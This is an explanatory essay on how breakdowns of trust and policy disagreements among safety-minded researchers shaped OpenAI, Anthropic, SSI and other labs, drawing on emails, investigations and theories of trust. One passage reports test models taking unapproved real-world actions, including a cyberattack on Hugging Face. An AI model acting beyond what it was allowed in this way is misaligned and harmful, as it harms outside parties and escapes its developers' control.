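# How breakdowns of trust among safety-minded researchers have reshaped AI organizations

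## The organizations, the people and the order of events

OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit that aimed to develop artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity. Over the next eleven years, most of its founders and many of its senior researchers left, and several of them started competitors. Dario Amodei and a group of colleagues founded Anthropic, Elon Musk founded xAI, Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, and Mira Murati founded Thinking Machines Lab. Many of these people and the colleagues they left behind agreed that advanced AI could be catastrophic, but in several of the splits at least one side said it had lost confidence in the other.

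A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Only a few companies can pay for the computing power this takes, which is one reason a quarrel among a dozen people can matter to everyone else. Most frontier labs have published a safety framework, a policy that sets out which safeguards each model capability requires. A framework might require, for instance, that if tests show a model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon, the lab must guard the model against theft and block dangerous answers before releasing it. The lab writes and applies the policy itself, and can change it. Anthropic has removed a pledge to halt development of its models if it fails to control their risks, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026).

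### What safety-minded researchers fear, and why they build AI anyway

A safety-minded researcher is someone who thinks advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, usually through a loss of human control, and who makes preventing it a main aim of their work, wherever they are employed. OpenAI's stated goal is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. Some researchers think such systems could escape control and threaten all of humanity, according to a Fortune (2024) report on departures from the company.

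Developers train a model on data and feedback instead of writing its aims by hand, then check how it behaves. A model can pass these checks and still pursue something else once circumstances change. That is a nuisance in a weak model, but the worry is that a model that surpassed people at planning, persuasion and hacking might be able to stop them from correcting it. Alignment is the work of making a model's aims match what its developers intend, and superintelligence is AI far beyond human ability at nearly everything. Many researchers expect superintelligence to arrive quickly once AI systems can do the research that improves AI.

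Nobody knows how likely such an outcome is. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Nolan (2026) quoted Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, who put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. Nolan compared this with a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 percent when the question specified loss of control. Hubinger's estimate is not equivalent to the survey's 10 percent, because his covers only ten years and the survey question had no deadline. The two survey answers are also hard to reconcile, since losing control is one of several ways AI could cause extinction and cannot be likelier than all of them combined. It would be unwise to rely heavily on either number.

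By the autumn of 2026 the fear had become less hypothetical, because models under internal test at Anthropic and OpenAI had taken unapproved actions in the outside world, including a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote that researchers still had no reliable way to align these systems, only methods that "nudge" them towards better behavior. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs had signed a letter asking for tools to slow the automated development of AI.

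OpenAI's founders gave one reason why people who believe this might work for the companies building AI. In its founding notice, OpenAI (2015) wrote that human-level AI could do society immense good or immense damage, and that when it came within reach, it would be important to have a leading research institution that put a good outcome for all above its own interest. This reasoning assumes that somebody will build the technology anyway, so it is better for careful people to get there first. Researchers who want to study the most capable models also need access to them, which the labs can provide.

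Jacob Coxon, who worked on training methods at OpenAI and then at Anthropic before resigning in September 2026, described the same reasoning as a trap. He said Anthropic's staff understand the danger well but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe no rival will act as responsibly as they will. Marks, who still worked at Anthropic and was speaking for himself, gave much the same explanation, citing commercial pressure as well as the fear of "less responsible" competitors. His account is probably stronger evidence than Coxon's on this point, because he had chosen to stay at the company he was describing.

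The argument for building works only for someone who trusts the leaders of their own lab more than the leaders of the others. A researcher who loses that trust but still expects somebody to build the technology has a reason to start another lab, which gives the existing labs one more rival to worry about. The argument is also convenient for companies with this much money at stake. In June 2026, Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock-market listing that Nolan reported could value the company at close to $2 trillion. In mid-November, *7 frustrierte Ex-OpenAI-Angestellte gehen an die Börse* (Lercher, 2026) still described the listing as planned.

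### The labs and the independent groups

OpenAI restructured in 2019 so it could raise capital, while its nonprofit board kept formal control. It is now a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has the same legal form. Former OpenAI staff founded it in January 2021. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes the Gemini models. It grew out of DeepMind, a London startup that Google bought in 2014. Musk founded xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, in 2023.

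The two youngest companies fit the definition of a frontier lab less well. Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with the single aim of building superintelligence safely. When the chipmaker Nvidia took a stake in July 2026, Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, described SSI as a lab with no product, so outsiders have little basis for judging its models. Murati launched Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. Its first large model, Inkling, came out in July 2026 and trailed the best Chinese models that anyone can download.

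Four independent groups are also relevant. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000, concluded by 2024 that further AI development leads by default to human extinction. METR tests what AI models can do on their own and investigates cases where they stray from instructions. Redwood Research, also in Berkeley, works on AI control, or ways to use a model safely even if it is trying to work against its developers. Epoch AI collects data on the computing power, cost and abilities of AI models.

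### The people

Sam Altman and Elon Musk were OpenAI's first co-chairs. Altman, who came from the startup accelerator Y Combinator, became chief executive and has held the post since, except for five days in November 2023. Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, was an original donor and left the board in 2018. Greg Brockman, formerly chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, took the same post at OpenAI and later became its president. Ilya Sutskever joined from Google as research director and later became chief scientist. Mira Murati ran research, product and partnerships from the end of 2020, became chief technology officer in 2022, and served briefly as interim chief executive when the board removed Altman.

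Dario Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016 and rose to vice president of research. He is now chief executive of Anthropic. His sister Daniela Amodei was OpenAI's vice president of safety and policy and is now Anthropic's president. She is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work that gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021 and joined Anthropic's staff in 2025. His ties to Open Philanthropy and both rival labs are relevant wherever his account of events is cited.

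Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, were independent directors of OpenAI in November 2023. OpenAI (2023) named them in its notice of Altman's removal, together with Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora. Jan Leike and Sutskever jointly led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future superintelligent systems. Leike has worked at Anthropic since May 2024.

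### Departures from 2015 to December 2026

The labs' notices are good evidence of when someone left, but not of why. OpenAI (2020) announced Dario Amodei's departure with thanks on both sides, and Altman said he looked forward to a "collaborative relationship" with the new project. When Sutskever left in 2024, six months after voting to remove Altman, OpenAI published a message in which Altman said he was "forever grateful" to him.

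Sources also differ on how many people left with Amodei and when Coxon posted about resigning. OpenAI wrote in 2020 that Amodei was leaving with "a handful" of colleagues. Harvey (2026), in *Inside the AI Breakup That Turned Into a $300 Billion Rivalry*, summarizing a Wall Street Journal investigation, counted his sister and a dozen others, some of whom may have left after OpenAI's announcement. Nolan dated Coxon's post to a Monday, which would be September 7, 2026, while Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, gave September 9. A dash in the table means only that no destination is listed.

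| Date | Who left what | What they founded or joined |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Brockman leaves Stripe; Sutskever leaves Google | Found OpenAI with Altman, Musk and others |
| February 2018 | Musk leaves OpenAI's board | Founds xAI in 2023 |
| December 2020 | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and colleagues leave OpenAI | Found Anthropic in January 2021 |
| January 2021 | Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, leaves OpenAI | Founds the Alignment Research Center, where METR began |
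| November 17, 2023 | OpenAI's board removes Altman; Brockman resigns | Both return to OpenAI within days |
| November 2023 | Toner, McCauley and Sutskever leave OpenAI's board | Sutskever stays at OpenAI as an employee |
| Early 2024 | William Saunders, Daniel Kokotajlo and Leopold Aschenbrenner (reportedly dismissed) leave OpenAI | Kokotajlo founds the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group; Aschenbrenner founds an investment firm |
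| May 2024 | Sutskever leaves OpenAI | Founds SSI in June 2024 |
| May 2024 | Leike leaves OpenAI | Joins Anthropic |
| August 2024 | John Schulman, a co-founder, leaves OpenAI | Joins Anthropic |
| September 2024 | Murati leaves OpenAI | Launches Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 |
| October 2024 | Miles Brundage, head of "AGI readiness", leaves OpenAI | Founds an institute for outside audits of AI companies in 2026 |
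| February 2025 | Schulman leaves Anthropic | Joins Thinking Machines Lab |
| July 2025 | Gross leaves SSI | Joins Meta Superintelligence Labs |
| Late 2025 | Andrea Vallone, a safety research lead, leaves OpenAI | Joins Anthropic |
| January 2026 | Barret Zoph and Luke Metz leave Thinking Machines Lab | Return to OpenAI |
| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma leaves Anthropic; Zoë Hitzig leaves OpenAI | — |
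| February 2026 | Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, co-founders, leave xAI | — |
| 2026, after February | Josh Achiam, chief futurist, and Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems, leave OpenAI | — |
| September 2026 | Coxon leaves Anthropic | — |
| September 2026 | Joe Benton leaves Anthropic; Josh Engels leaves Google DeepMind | Join METR |
| By October 3, 2026 | David Robinson, who led transparency work on the safety team, leaves OpenAI | — |

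A list like this can mislead because it includes only people prominent enough for reporters to notice. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in 2026 and Anthropic about 5,300. People in the technology industry change jobs all the time, as Tech Brew (2026) noted when it reported that half of xAI's founding members had left. Gizmodo, which mocked the turnover among OpenAI's safety leaders, conceded that it had no direct evidence that Heidecke's exit was part of a pruning of safety procedures.

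Fortune (2024) reported that three of OpenAI's 11 original founders remained at the company after Schulman left, and that by August 2024 around half of its safety-focused staff had left in the preceding months. Ordinary turnover would not easily explain a loss that large.

Until 2025, safety researchers who changed labs mostly went from OpenAI to Anthropic, and Vallone took the same route (TechBriefly, 2026). By 2026, people were leaving Anthropic too. Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that safety researchers had publicly quit both companies within a week in February. In September, Benton, who had led a safety research team at Anthropic, chose an independent group over another lab, as did Engels, according to International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026). Robinson resigned from OpenAI within weeks. He wanted AI labs to run like nuclear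 plants, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*.

Knowing when people left and where they went does not explain why they split when they feared the same catastrophe, or how the split changed what the labs tell each other, how hard they race and whether they can keep to common safety standards.

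## Distrust and disagreement, and how to tell them apart

Two researchers who fear the same catastrophe can fall out because one thinks the other's plan is wrong, or because she likes his plan but does not believe he will carry it out. The first is a disagreement of substance, a dispute about what to do that would remain even if each side fully believed the other's word. The second is distrust, the belief that a person or organization will not keep its word, or will not tell the truth, when it matters.

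Disagreement and distrust need different remedies. New evidence or a compromise might settle a disagreement over how fast to build AI. But neither helps much when one side expects the other to ignore the compromise. That side would want outside audits, an enforceable contract or different leaders.

### What it means to trust someone

People often rely on others they do not trust. Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) gives the example of a local shop where somebody has poisoned the food. Customers with nowhere else to go keep buying there, and may count on the shopkeeper's wish for profit to make him careful. To trust him, they would also have to count on his good will, leaving themselves open to harm they do not expect him to do. This is why betrayal requires trust. Immanuel Kant's neighbors, who used his regular habits as a clock, might have felt disappointed if he had slept in one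 day, but he would not have betrayed them. An employee of an AI lab might likewise rely on its chief executive to avoid a scandal before a stock-market listing without trusting him, but only while he had an incentive to avoid one.

Baier also thought that we trust a person with a particular thing and leave them some discretion over how to look after it. A babysitter who repaints the nursery purple has gone beyond what the parents trusted him to do, even if he meant well. A researcher may trust her lab's leaders with her salary and reputation but not with the decision to release a dangerous model, so in any quarrel it helps to ask exactly what one person no longer trusted the other to do.

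Trust may not depend on good will, though. Critics cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* point out that we trust strangers without assuming they wish us well, and distrust careless people without thinking they wish us harm. The philosopher Katherine Hawley argued instead that to distrust someone is to believe they have a commitment to do something and still not rely on them to do it. Her account fits AI labs better, because most of their quarrels involve promises, and few safety researchers think their bosses bear them ill will.

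One weakness of Hawley's account is that it counts some hedging as distrust. A financier who buys insurance against loan defaults believes the borrowers have committed to repay and does not rely on them to do so, yet he hardly distrusts them. A lab that prepares for a rival to break a safety promise may be hedging in the same way. People can also neither trust nor distrust someone, such as a new colleague they know nothing about.

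In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. They argued that this willingness depends partly on the truster's temperament and partly on how the truster perceives the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is competence in the relevant area, such as protecting a model from theft. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the truster, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is sticking to principles that the truster finds acceptable.

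The last of these definitions counts some disagreement as distrust. A chief executive who openly pursues profit at all costs, and does exactly what he says, lacks integrity in this sense to anyone who rejects his principles. That suited Mayer and colleagues because they wanted to predict whether people would take risks with one another, and the reason someone's integrity seems low matters little for that prediction. But the reason matters a great deal when explaining a split. Under the narrower definition of distrust, which concerns only keeping one's word and telling the truth, people can oppose someone without distrusting him. This definition does cover doubts about a lab's ability to keep a promise it sincerely made, but that is a much milder accusation than lying.

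### Trust in a person and trust in a company

Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can trust a company. Hawley doubted it. She thought we merely rely on companies, and that our trust or anger belongs with the people inside them or with the wider social system. Bennett (2023), in *Trusting groups*, accepted part of her case. He allowed that anger at BP after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill may differ in kind from resentment of a person, because BP's negligence was not a personal slight. But he argued that organizations make commitments and are more or less able to act on them, and that we can trust them on that basis. If we could only rely on organizations, it would be hard to explain why it sounds odd to say that a corrupt politician "trusts" the weak courts he relies on to stay out of prison.

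The practical difference for an AI lab is that the people who make a promise can leave before it falls due. Holden Karnofsky, who argued in 2026 for loosening Anthropic's safety commitments, had not worked there when the company made them. A researcher who trusts a chief executive completely must still ask whether his board, investors and successor would keep his promises. *Public Trust* (2013) also treats trust in someone in their official role as part of trust in institutions. A researcher might trust an old friend with her secrets but not as chief executive, a role in which other people have claims on him.

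### Why safety policies mix the two

A safety framework is mostly a promise about how a lab will handle models that do not exist yet, and outsiders have trouble checking whether the lab keeps it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) found it often unclear whether companies adhere to their own frameworks, and proposed that independent reviewers assess this. Labs control the access such reviews would need. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), real assurance requires information that companies do not publish, and developers can strongly influence when assessments happen, what they cover and whether the results become public.

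An outsider reading a lab's framework therefore has to judge the lab as well as the text. If she expects the lab to abandon the framework under pressure, even an excellent one is worth little to her. She may then call it inadequate, which sounds like a disagreement about its contents. Conversely, someone who dislikes a framework may find it more effective to accuse the people who wrote it of bad faith.

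### A worked example

Suppose a lab promises not to release any model until outside testers approve it. A researcher values working there at 10 if the lab keeps the promise and at 2 if it breaks it, and she values leaving at 5. If p is the probability she assigns to the lab keeping its promise, staying is worth 10p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 8p, which exceeds 5 only when p is above 37.5 percent. If she puts p at 30 percent, staying is worth 4.4, so she leaves even though she fully agrees with the policy.

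Her colleague thinks outside testing is a waste of time. He values the job at 4 even if the lab keeps its promise, and at less if it doesn't. Leaving is worth 5 to him, as it is to her, so he leaves no matter how much he trusts the lab's leaders.

The researcher is following a rule that the sociologist James Coleman proposed in 1990. In *On the Reliability of Trusting*, Harvey James (2001) explains that under this rule one should trust someone when p/(1 − p) is greater than L/G. Here p is the probability that the other party is trustworthy, G is the gain if they are, and L is the loss if they aren't, with both gain and loss measured against walking away. For the researcher, G is 5 and L is 3, so she needs the odds that the other party is trustworthy to be better than 3 to 5.

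It is easy to misread a resignation as a loss of trust. If a rival lab raises the value of leaving from 5 to 7, the threshold rises from 3/8 to 5/8, and a researcher who thinks the promise has a 50 percent chance of being kept will leave although her trust has not changed. Or suppose leaving is still worth 5, but she thinks a broken promise could lead to catastrophe and values that outcome at −10 instead of 2. She now needs 75 percent confidence to stay. Two people who trust the same leaders equally, at 60 percent, can therefore make different choices because they disagree about the danger.

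Harvey James objected that Coleman's rule treats p as given and offers no alternative to trusting except quitting. In his model, an employer can pay to monitor a worker, which makes the worker more likely to do the job. Suppose audits raise the researcher's confidence from 30 to 60 percent, but dealing with them lowers her payoff by 1. Staying is then worth 5.8 to her, so she stays. Audits would not sway her colleague, who never doubted the lab's word. Offering verification before people leave is therefore one way for a lab to find out whether its problem is distrust or disagreement.

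In the same model, a worker is less likely to deliver when the agreed task is harder, and the temptation to shirk depends on incentives as well as character. By that reasoning, a lab is more likely to keep a promise to publish a report than a promise to stop training a valuable model.

### Four tests for real cases

The most direct test is whether the dispute would continue if each side fully believed what the other said. Imagine that an employee objects to a release date and the chief executive promises to finish safety testing first. If a reliable guarantee would satisfy her, the problem is distrust. If she would still object, perhaps because she thinks no existing test is good enough, they disagree on substance. Nobody can run this test after the fact, and the employee may not know what would have satisfied her. The test also works badly when the promise was vague, because two people can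 both believe it but interpret it differently.

It is easier to establish what someone demanded before leaving. Someone who asks for a slower release schedule wants a new policy, whereas someone who wants the chief executive gone probably distrusts him. But directors may want a new chief executive simply because they prefer a different strategy. A demand for outside audits is also ambiguous, because audits are a policy but appeal mainly to people who distrust those in charge. Some people ask for nothing before they go, choosing what the economist Albert Hirschman called exit over voice.

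A few researchers who leave a lab go on to run their own, and their policies there can help show whether they left over distrust or disagreement. If a founder adopts much the same policy as his old lab, he probably didn't leave mainly over policy. This evidence weakens with time, because he has to raise money and keep up with rivals, and he may have changed his mind. Distrust can also push him towards a policy he once opposed. If he thinks a victory for his old lab would be almost as bad as disaster, a belief called enmity in one formal model of the AI race, he has a reason to race against it. Comparing policies doesn't help with most people who resign, because they never run a lab.

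The remaining test is whether the person who left had raised the stated reason before the break. A complaint made a year earlier is more credible than one that first appears when both sides are defending their reputations, though some people complain for years and then leave for more money. The test probably undercounts distrust. Baier observed that most of us notice trust most easily after it suddenly ends, and an employee who discovers a lie and resigns the same week will have no record of earlier complaints. Neither will one who kept quiet to protect her job.

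Research on exit interviews also suggests caution about the reasons people give for leaving. Robyn Johns's *Human Resource Practitioners' Perceived Usefulness of the Exit Interview Process* (2007) cites several studies that question whether departing employees answer truthfully, including one whose author thought that most keep their real reasons to themselves. But about 90 percent of the 57 personnel staff Johns surveyed in Australia thought that leavers were at least somewhat honest. This is weak evidence of honesty, because she found her respondents by asking ten practitioners to pass the questionnaire on, and an interviewer who hears a plausible lie may never find out.

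Exit interviews can mislead even when the answers are honest, because they leave out the people who stayed. *Evaluating Reasons for Nursing Turnover* compared exit interviews at a hospital with a study that followed both the nurses who resigned and those who remained. Accounts of AI labs have the same problem. Jacob Coxon and Samuel Marks described the race between labs in similar terms, but Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Marks stayed, so their shared complaint cannot by itself explain why only one of them left.

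### When a lab drops a safety promise

A broken safety promise seems to involve both distrust and disagreement, because the lab has gone back on its word and adopted a policy that critics may think is dangerous. Anthropic's decision to remove its pledge to pause development is a good test of this objection.

The pledge was part of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework Anthropic first published in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic (2026) announced a new version on February 24, describing the policy as a "voluntary framework". An executive explained the new version by saying that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety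 restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic updated the policy again in May.

Critics objected to different things. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, an online forum popular with safety researchers, thought the old policy was unworkable given Anthropic's goals and that the company was right to drop it. He also thought Anthropic had broken a promise and should be held accountable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, agreed that the company had broken promises, and wrote that essentially nobody wanted it to keep the pledge merely because it had made it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had never believed in the policy, remarked that he would probably have felt betrayed if he had, which is Baier's point about betrayal.

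In Anthropic's defense, Sam Bowman, who works there, said the company had misjudged how favorable the political environment would be, and that the new commitments offered more transparency that outsiders could verify. Karnofsky, defending the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, said he had always expected major revisions to a new kind of policy. A commenter replied that people had made career decisions because of the pledge, and that the new policy seemed less safe.

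It therefore helps to ask each person separately whether the lab broke its word and whether the new policy is worse. Habryka said the lab had broken its word but that the new policy was not worse, so his complaint was about trust. The commenter answered yes to both questions. The objection holds for people like the commenter, and no test can measure how much of their anger comes from distrust and how much from disagreement.

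### Which evidence to prefer

The two sides also disagreed about whether Anthropic had made a promise at all. Habryka said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky could not recall hearing such assurances firsthand, and pointed out that his own earlier writing had allowed for escape clauses. Both accounts rely on memory, one from a persistent critic of the company and the other from an employee married to its president.

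Evan Hubinger's comments from before the change are better evidence. He had told a critic that the policy was "very clear" about the conditions under which Anthropic committed to pausing. Hubinger now says he was explaining what the conditions were and did not mean to rule out changing them. His wording supports Habryka's claim that Anthropic staff presented the pledge as a commitment, but it does not show that they called it permanent.

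Documents written during a dispute generally deserve the most weight, because their writers did not know how it would end, but they vary in quality. Bennett describes three ways to find out whether a factory is polluting a river: accept its public statements, read the evidence it submits to regulators, or test the waste water. In a dispute at a lab, the nearest thing to testing the water is reading a private message whose writer never expected outsiders to see it. A press notice also dates from the time, but the company chose every word. Lawsuits make private messages public, though each side picks the ones that help its case.

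Sworn testimony comes next. A witness can be prosecuted for lying and has to answer the other side's lawyers, but she may be describing events from years ago and can often truthfully say that she does not remember. People who give later interviews don't risk prosecution for lying, and they usually have a reputation to protect and sometimes own shares in one of the companies.

Statements by commercial rivals deserve the least weight, since a rival can gain customers and recruits by making another lab look dishonest. Mayer and colleagues cite researchers from the 1950s who judged a speaker's trustworthiness by whether he had a motive to lie. By the same reasoning, a rival's statement deserves more weight when it goes against the rival's interest.

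One person can supply every kind of evidence, so each statement should be judged by its circumstances. An email Elon Musk wrote while on OpenAI's board is better evidence of why he left than anything he has said about the company since founding xAI.

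## The first splits at OpenAI and the founding of Anthropic

In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. They announced OpenAI that December. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes their exchange.

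Musk feared what Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google's DeepMind, might do. In February 2016, Musk told Greg Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Brockman and Ilya Sutskever later wrote that they too worried Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship".

Only part of this was doubt about anyone's honesty. Musk had apparently called safety work at other institutions a "fig leaf", a phrase Brockman repeated to him in 2018, so he doubted that they meant what they said. But the released emails contain no example of Hassabis lying or breaking a promise. The founders mainly feared that one company would hold too much power, and they would have feared this even if Hassabis were completely honest.

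Altman's email is also weaker evidence of his motives than it looks, because he was courting a donor. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a long investigation of Altman in The New Yorker in April 2026. Marantz said in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI* that many of the researchers Altman needed were frightened of AI, and that Altman won them over by saying he was just as scared. But Altman had also warned of the danger publicly, writing on his blog in 2015 that a superhuman AI might wipe people out while pursuing an unrelated goal.

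The promise to be better than Google helped OpenAI hire. Marantz said Sutskever turned down $6 million a year at Google to join. The day after its launch, OpenAI raised each founding employee's salary by $100,000 and asked them in return to promise personally to ignore rival offers and trust the company to take care of them. People who had accepted less money because they believed in the leaders' intentions had more reason to feel betrayed if they came to doubt those intentions.

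### Who would control a for-profit OpenAI

By the summer of 2017 the founders had decided they needed far more computing power. Sutskever told Musk in July that OpenAI should expand from 600 graphics chips to 5,000 as soon as possible, and guessed that AGI would take less than $10 billion in hardware. Brockman reported the next day that Musk thought a nonprofit might no longer be the right structure, and said that he and Sutskever agreed. Neither side objected to a for-profit company, but they argued about who would control it.

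In September, Musk proposed a seven-member board on which he could appoint four directors and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold the other three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control" but that this would "change quickly". He expected the board to grow to about 16 members, which would reduce his share to a quarter. But under his proposal nobody could join the board unless all but one of the existing directors agreed, so any two of his appointees could have blocked new members, and the other founders would have had to trust him to let his control lapse.

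On September 20, Brockman and Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that he claimed not to want control of AGI but had shown during the negotiation that absolute control was extremely important to him. Even if he meant what he said, they thought he might change his mind as the company got close to AGI, so it was a bad idea to create a structure that would let him become a dictator. They told Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgment, and that his reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing. They admitted that they had not told the full truth themselves, and that the prospect of money had kept them from raising the question of control earlier.

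Musk replied nine minutes later that this was the "final straw". He said he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay, because otherwise he was a fool paying for them to create a startup. Altman told Shivon Zilis, an associate of Musk's who relayed messages between the two sides, that he had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever and needed ten days away to decide whether he wanted to work with them. Within three days, all four men had said they did not fully trust at least one of the others. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* covers this correspondence.

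In August, Brockman and Sutskever had told Zilis that their one non-negotiable demand was an ironclad agreement that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. An enforceable guarantee might therefore have satisfied them. This suggests that the 2017 talks collapsed mostly because of distrust, though both sides also wanted power and a large share of the company.

Musk's departure five months later had more to do with strategy. On January 31, 2018, he wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to work for Musk at Tesla, suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla and using the carmaker's revenue to pay for research. Musk forwarded this to Brockman and Sutskever, adding that Tesla was the only path that could hope to compete. OpenAI says that Musk proposed merging it into Tesla before he resigned, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's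 legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. As a party to the lawsuit, OpenAI has an obvious interest in saying so, but the forwarded email largely supports its account. Musk left the board effective February 20, though in late March Zilis had to remind him that he was technically still a director and should send a one-line resignation.

Musk later accused OpenAI of a "bait and switch" in an October 2022 text to Altman, and his case against the company went to trial in 2026. His own emails make it hard to believe that he left to defend the nonprofit. ABC News reported that his wealth manager had registered a for-profit corporation for OpenAI in September 2017, and when Altman sent him a draft announcement of the company's new for-profit arm in March 2019, he asked only that OpenAI make clear he had no financial interest in it. But when the 2017 talks collapsed, he had told the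 others to leave or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and he kept funding them on that understanding. So he may have a fair complaint about what OpenAI did later, even if it doesn't explain why he left.

Musk still feared DeepMind after he left OpenAI's board. In December 2018 he wrote in an email that without a dramatic change, OpenAI's chance of being relevant was "0%. Not 1%." He added that humanity's future was unfortunately in the hands of Hassabis, who is named in the version of the email that Tech Emails published.

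### What Dario Amodei's group disagreed with

Dario Amodei considered joining OpenAI at its founding but was unsure and went to Google, then changed his mind in 2016. Two investigations from the spring of 2026 give the fullest accounts of why he later left OpenAI. Keach Hagey and Berber Jin (2026) of The Wall Street Journal, in an article republished by To Vima, interviewed current and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic and people close to their leaders. Farrow and Marantz spoke to more than a hundred people and drew on Amodei's own notes. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes their article at length in *OpenAI #16* (2026).

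The earliest quarrel in either account was in early 2016 at a group house in San Francisco, where Amodei lived with his sister Daniela and her fiancé, Holden Karnofsky. Brockman, a friend of Daniela's, argued that if AI was going to change everyone's life, its makers had to tell all 300 million Americans what was coming. Amodei and Karnofsky thought it might be unwise to broadcast the most dramatic forecasts, and Amodei wanted to tell the government first. Brockman concluded that they didn't want the public to know, and years later he saw the conversation as an example of the basic difference between OpenAI and Anthropic.

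The disagreement was about substance, and nobody involved seems to have doubted anyone's honesty. Hindsight may have made it seem more important than it was at the time, because Amodei is now one of the most vocal public figures on the dangers of AI, which is roughly what Brockman was asking for. Ten-year-old memories of a conversation at home are also poor evidence for either side. When Bloomberg's Emily Chang asked Amodei in June 2026 what the housemates had debated, he talked about advising Karnofsky's philanthropy on biology and said he had been a biological scientist at the time. But he had been working on AI since November 2014, when he joined the Chinese search company Baidu.

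A more serious dispute began in the fall of 2017. Amodei had hired an adviser on ethics and policy, who gave OpenAI's leaders a presentation on how the lab could help AI companies, and eventually governments, coordinate. Hagey and Jin report that Brockman took from it the idea of raising money by selling AGI to governments. When Amodei asked which governments, Brockman named the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council, which include Russia and China, reasoning that this would not upset the world order. Amodei thought this was close to treason and considered quitting.

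The two investigations differ on how far the idea went. Hagey and Jin say that people at OpenAI briefly discussed it. Farrow and Marantz, citing several people involved and documents from the time, report that executives grew more excited about it and discussed it with at least one potential donor. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and later a co-founder of Anthropic, told Farrow and Marantz that Brockman wanted to set up a prisoner's dilemma in which countries would be afraid not to pay. Brockman says he was not serious. OpenAI says it was one of many ideas. According to Marantz, one defense was that the company had discussed giving the technology away instead of selling it.

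Brockman's denial is not very convincing. In July 2017, before the presentation, he had emailed Musk a three-stage plan for OpenAI that ended in a "government project" with no date. The email doesn't mention selling anything to rival powers, but he was clearly considering doing more with governments than advising them.

This was also a dispute about policy. Amodei was alarmed because he believed Brockman was serious about the plan. But the way the dispute ended raised a question about Altman's character. OpenAI dropped the plan after several employees talked about leaving. Page Hedley, the company's adviser on ethics and policy, told Farrow and Marantz that the risk of losing staff always weighed more with Altman than the risk of a war between great powers. That is one critic's interpretation of Altman's motives, and if Altman dropped a bad plan because his staff hated it, he at least listened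 to them.

### The promises Amodei thought Altman had broken

After Musk left, Altman and Amodei agreed that employees had lost faith in Brockman and Sutskever. Amodei said he would stay if Altman promised that the two men would not be in charge, and Altman promised. According to Hagey and Jin, Amodei then learned from a remark Brockman made in a meeting that Altman had told Brockman and Sutskever they could fire him if they ever thought he was doing a bad job.

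All three men confirmed to Farrow and Marantz that this pact existed. Altman disputed their description of it as a secret deal to make him chief executive, and said he took the job only because others asked him to. Brockman called the pact informal and said Altman had offered it over their objections, for purely altruistic reasons.

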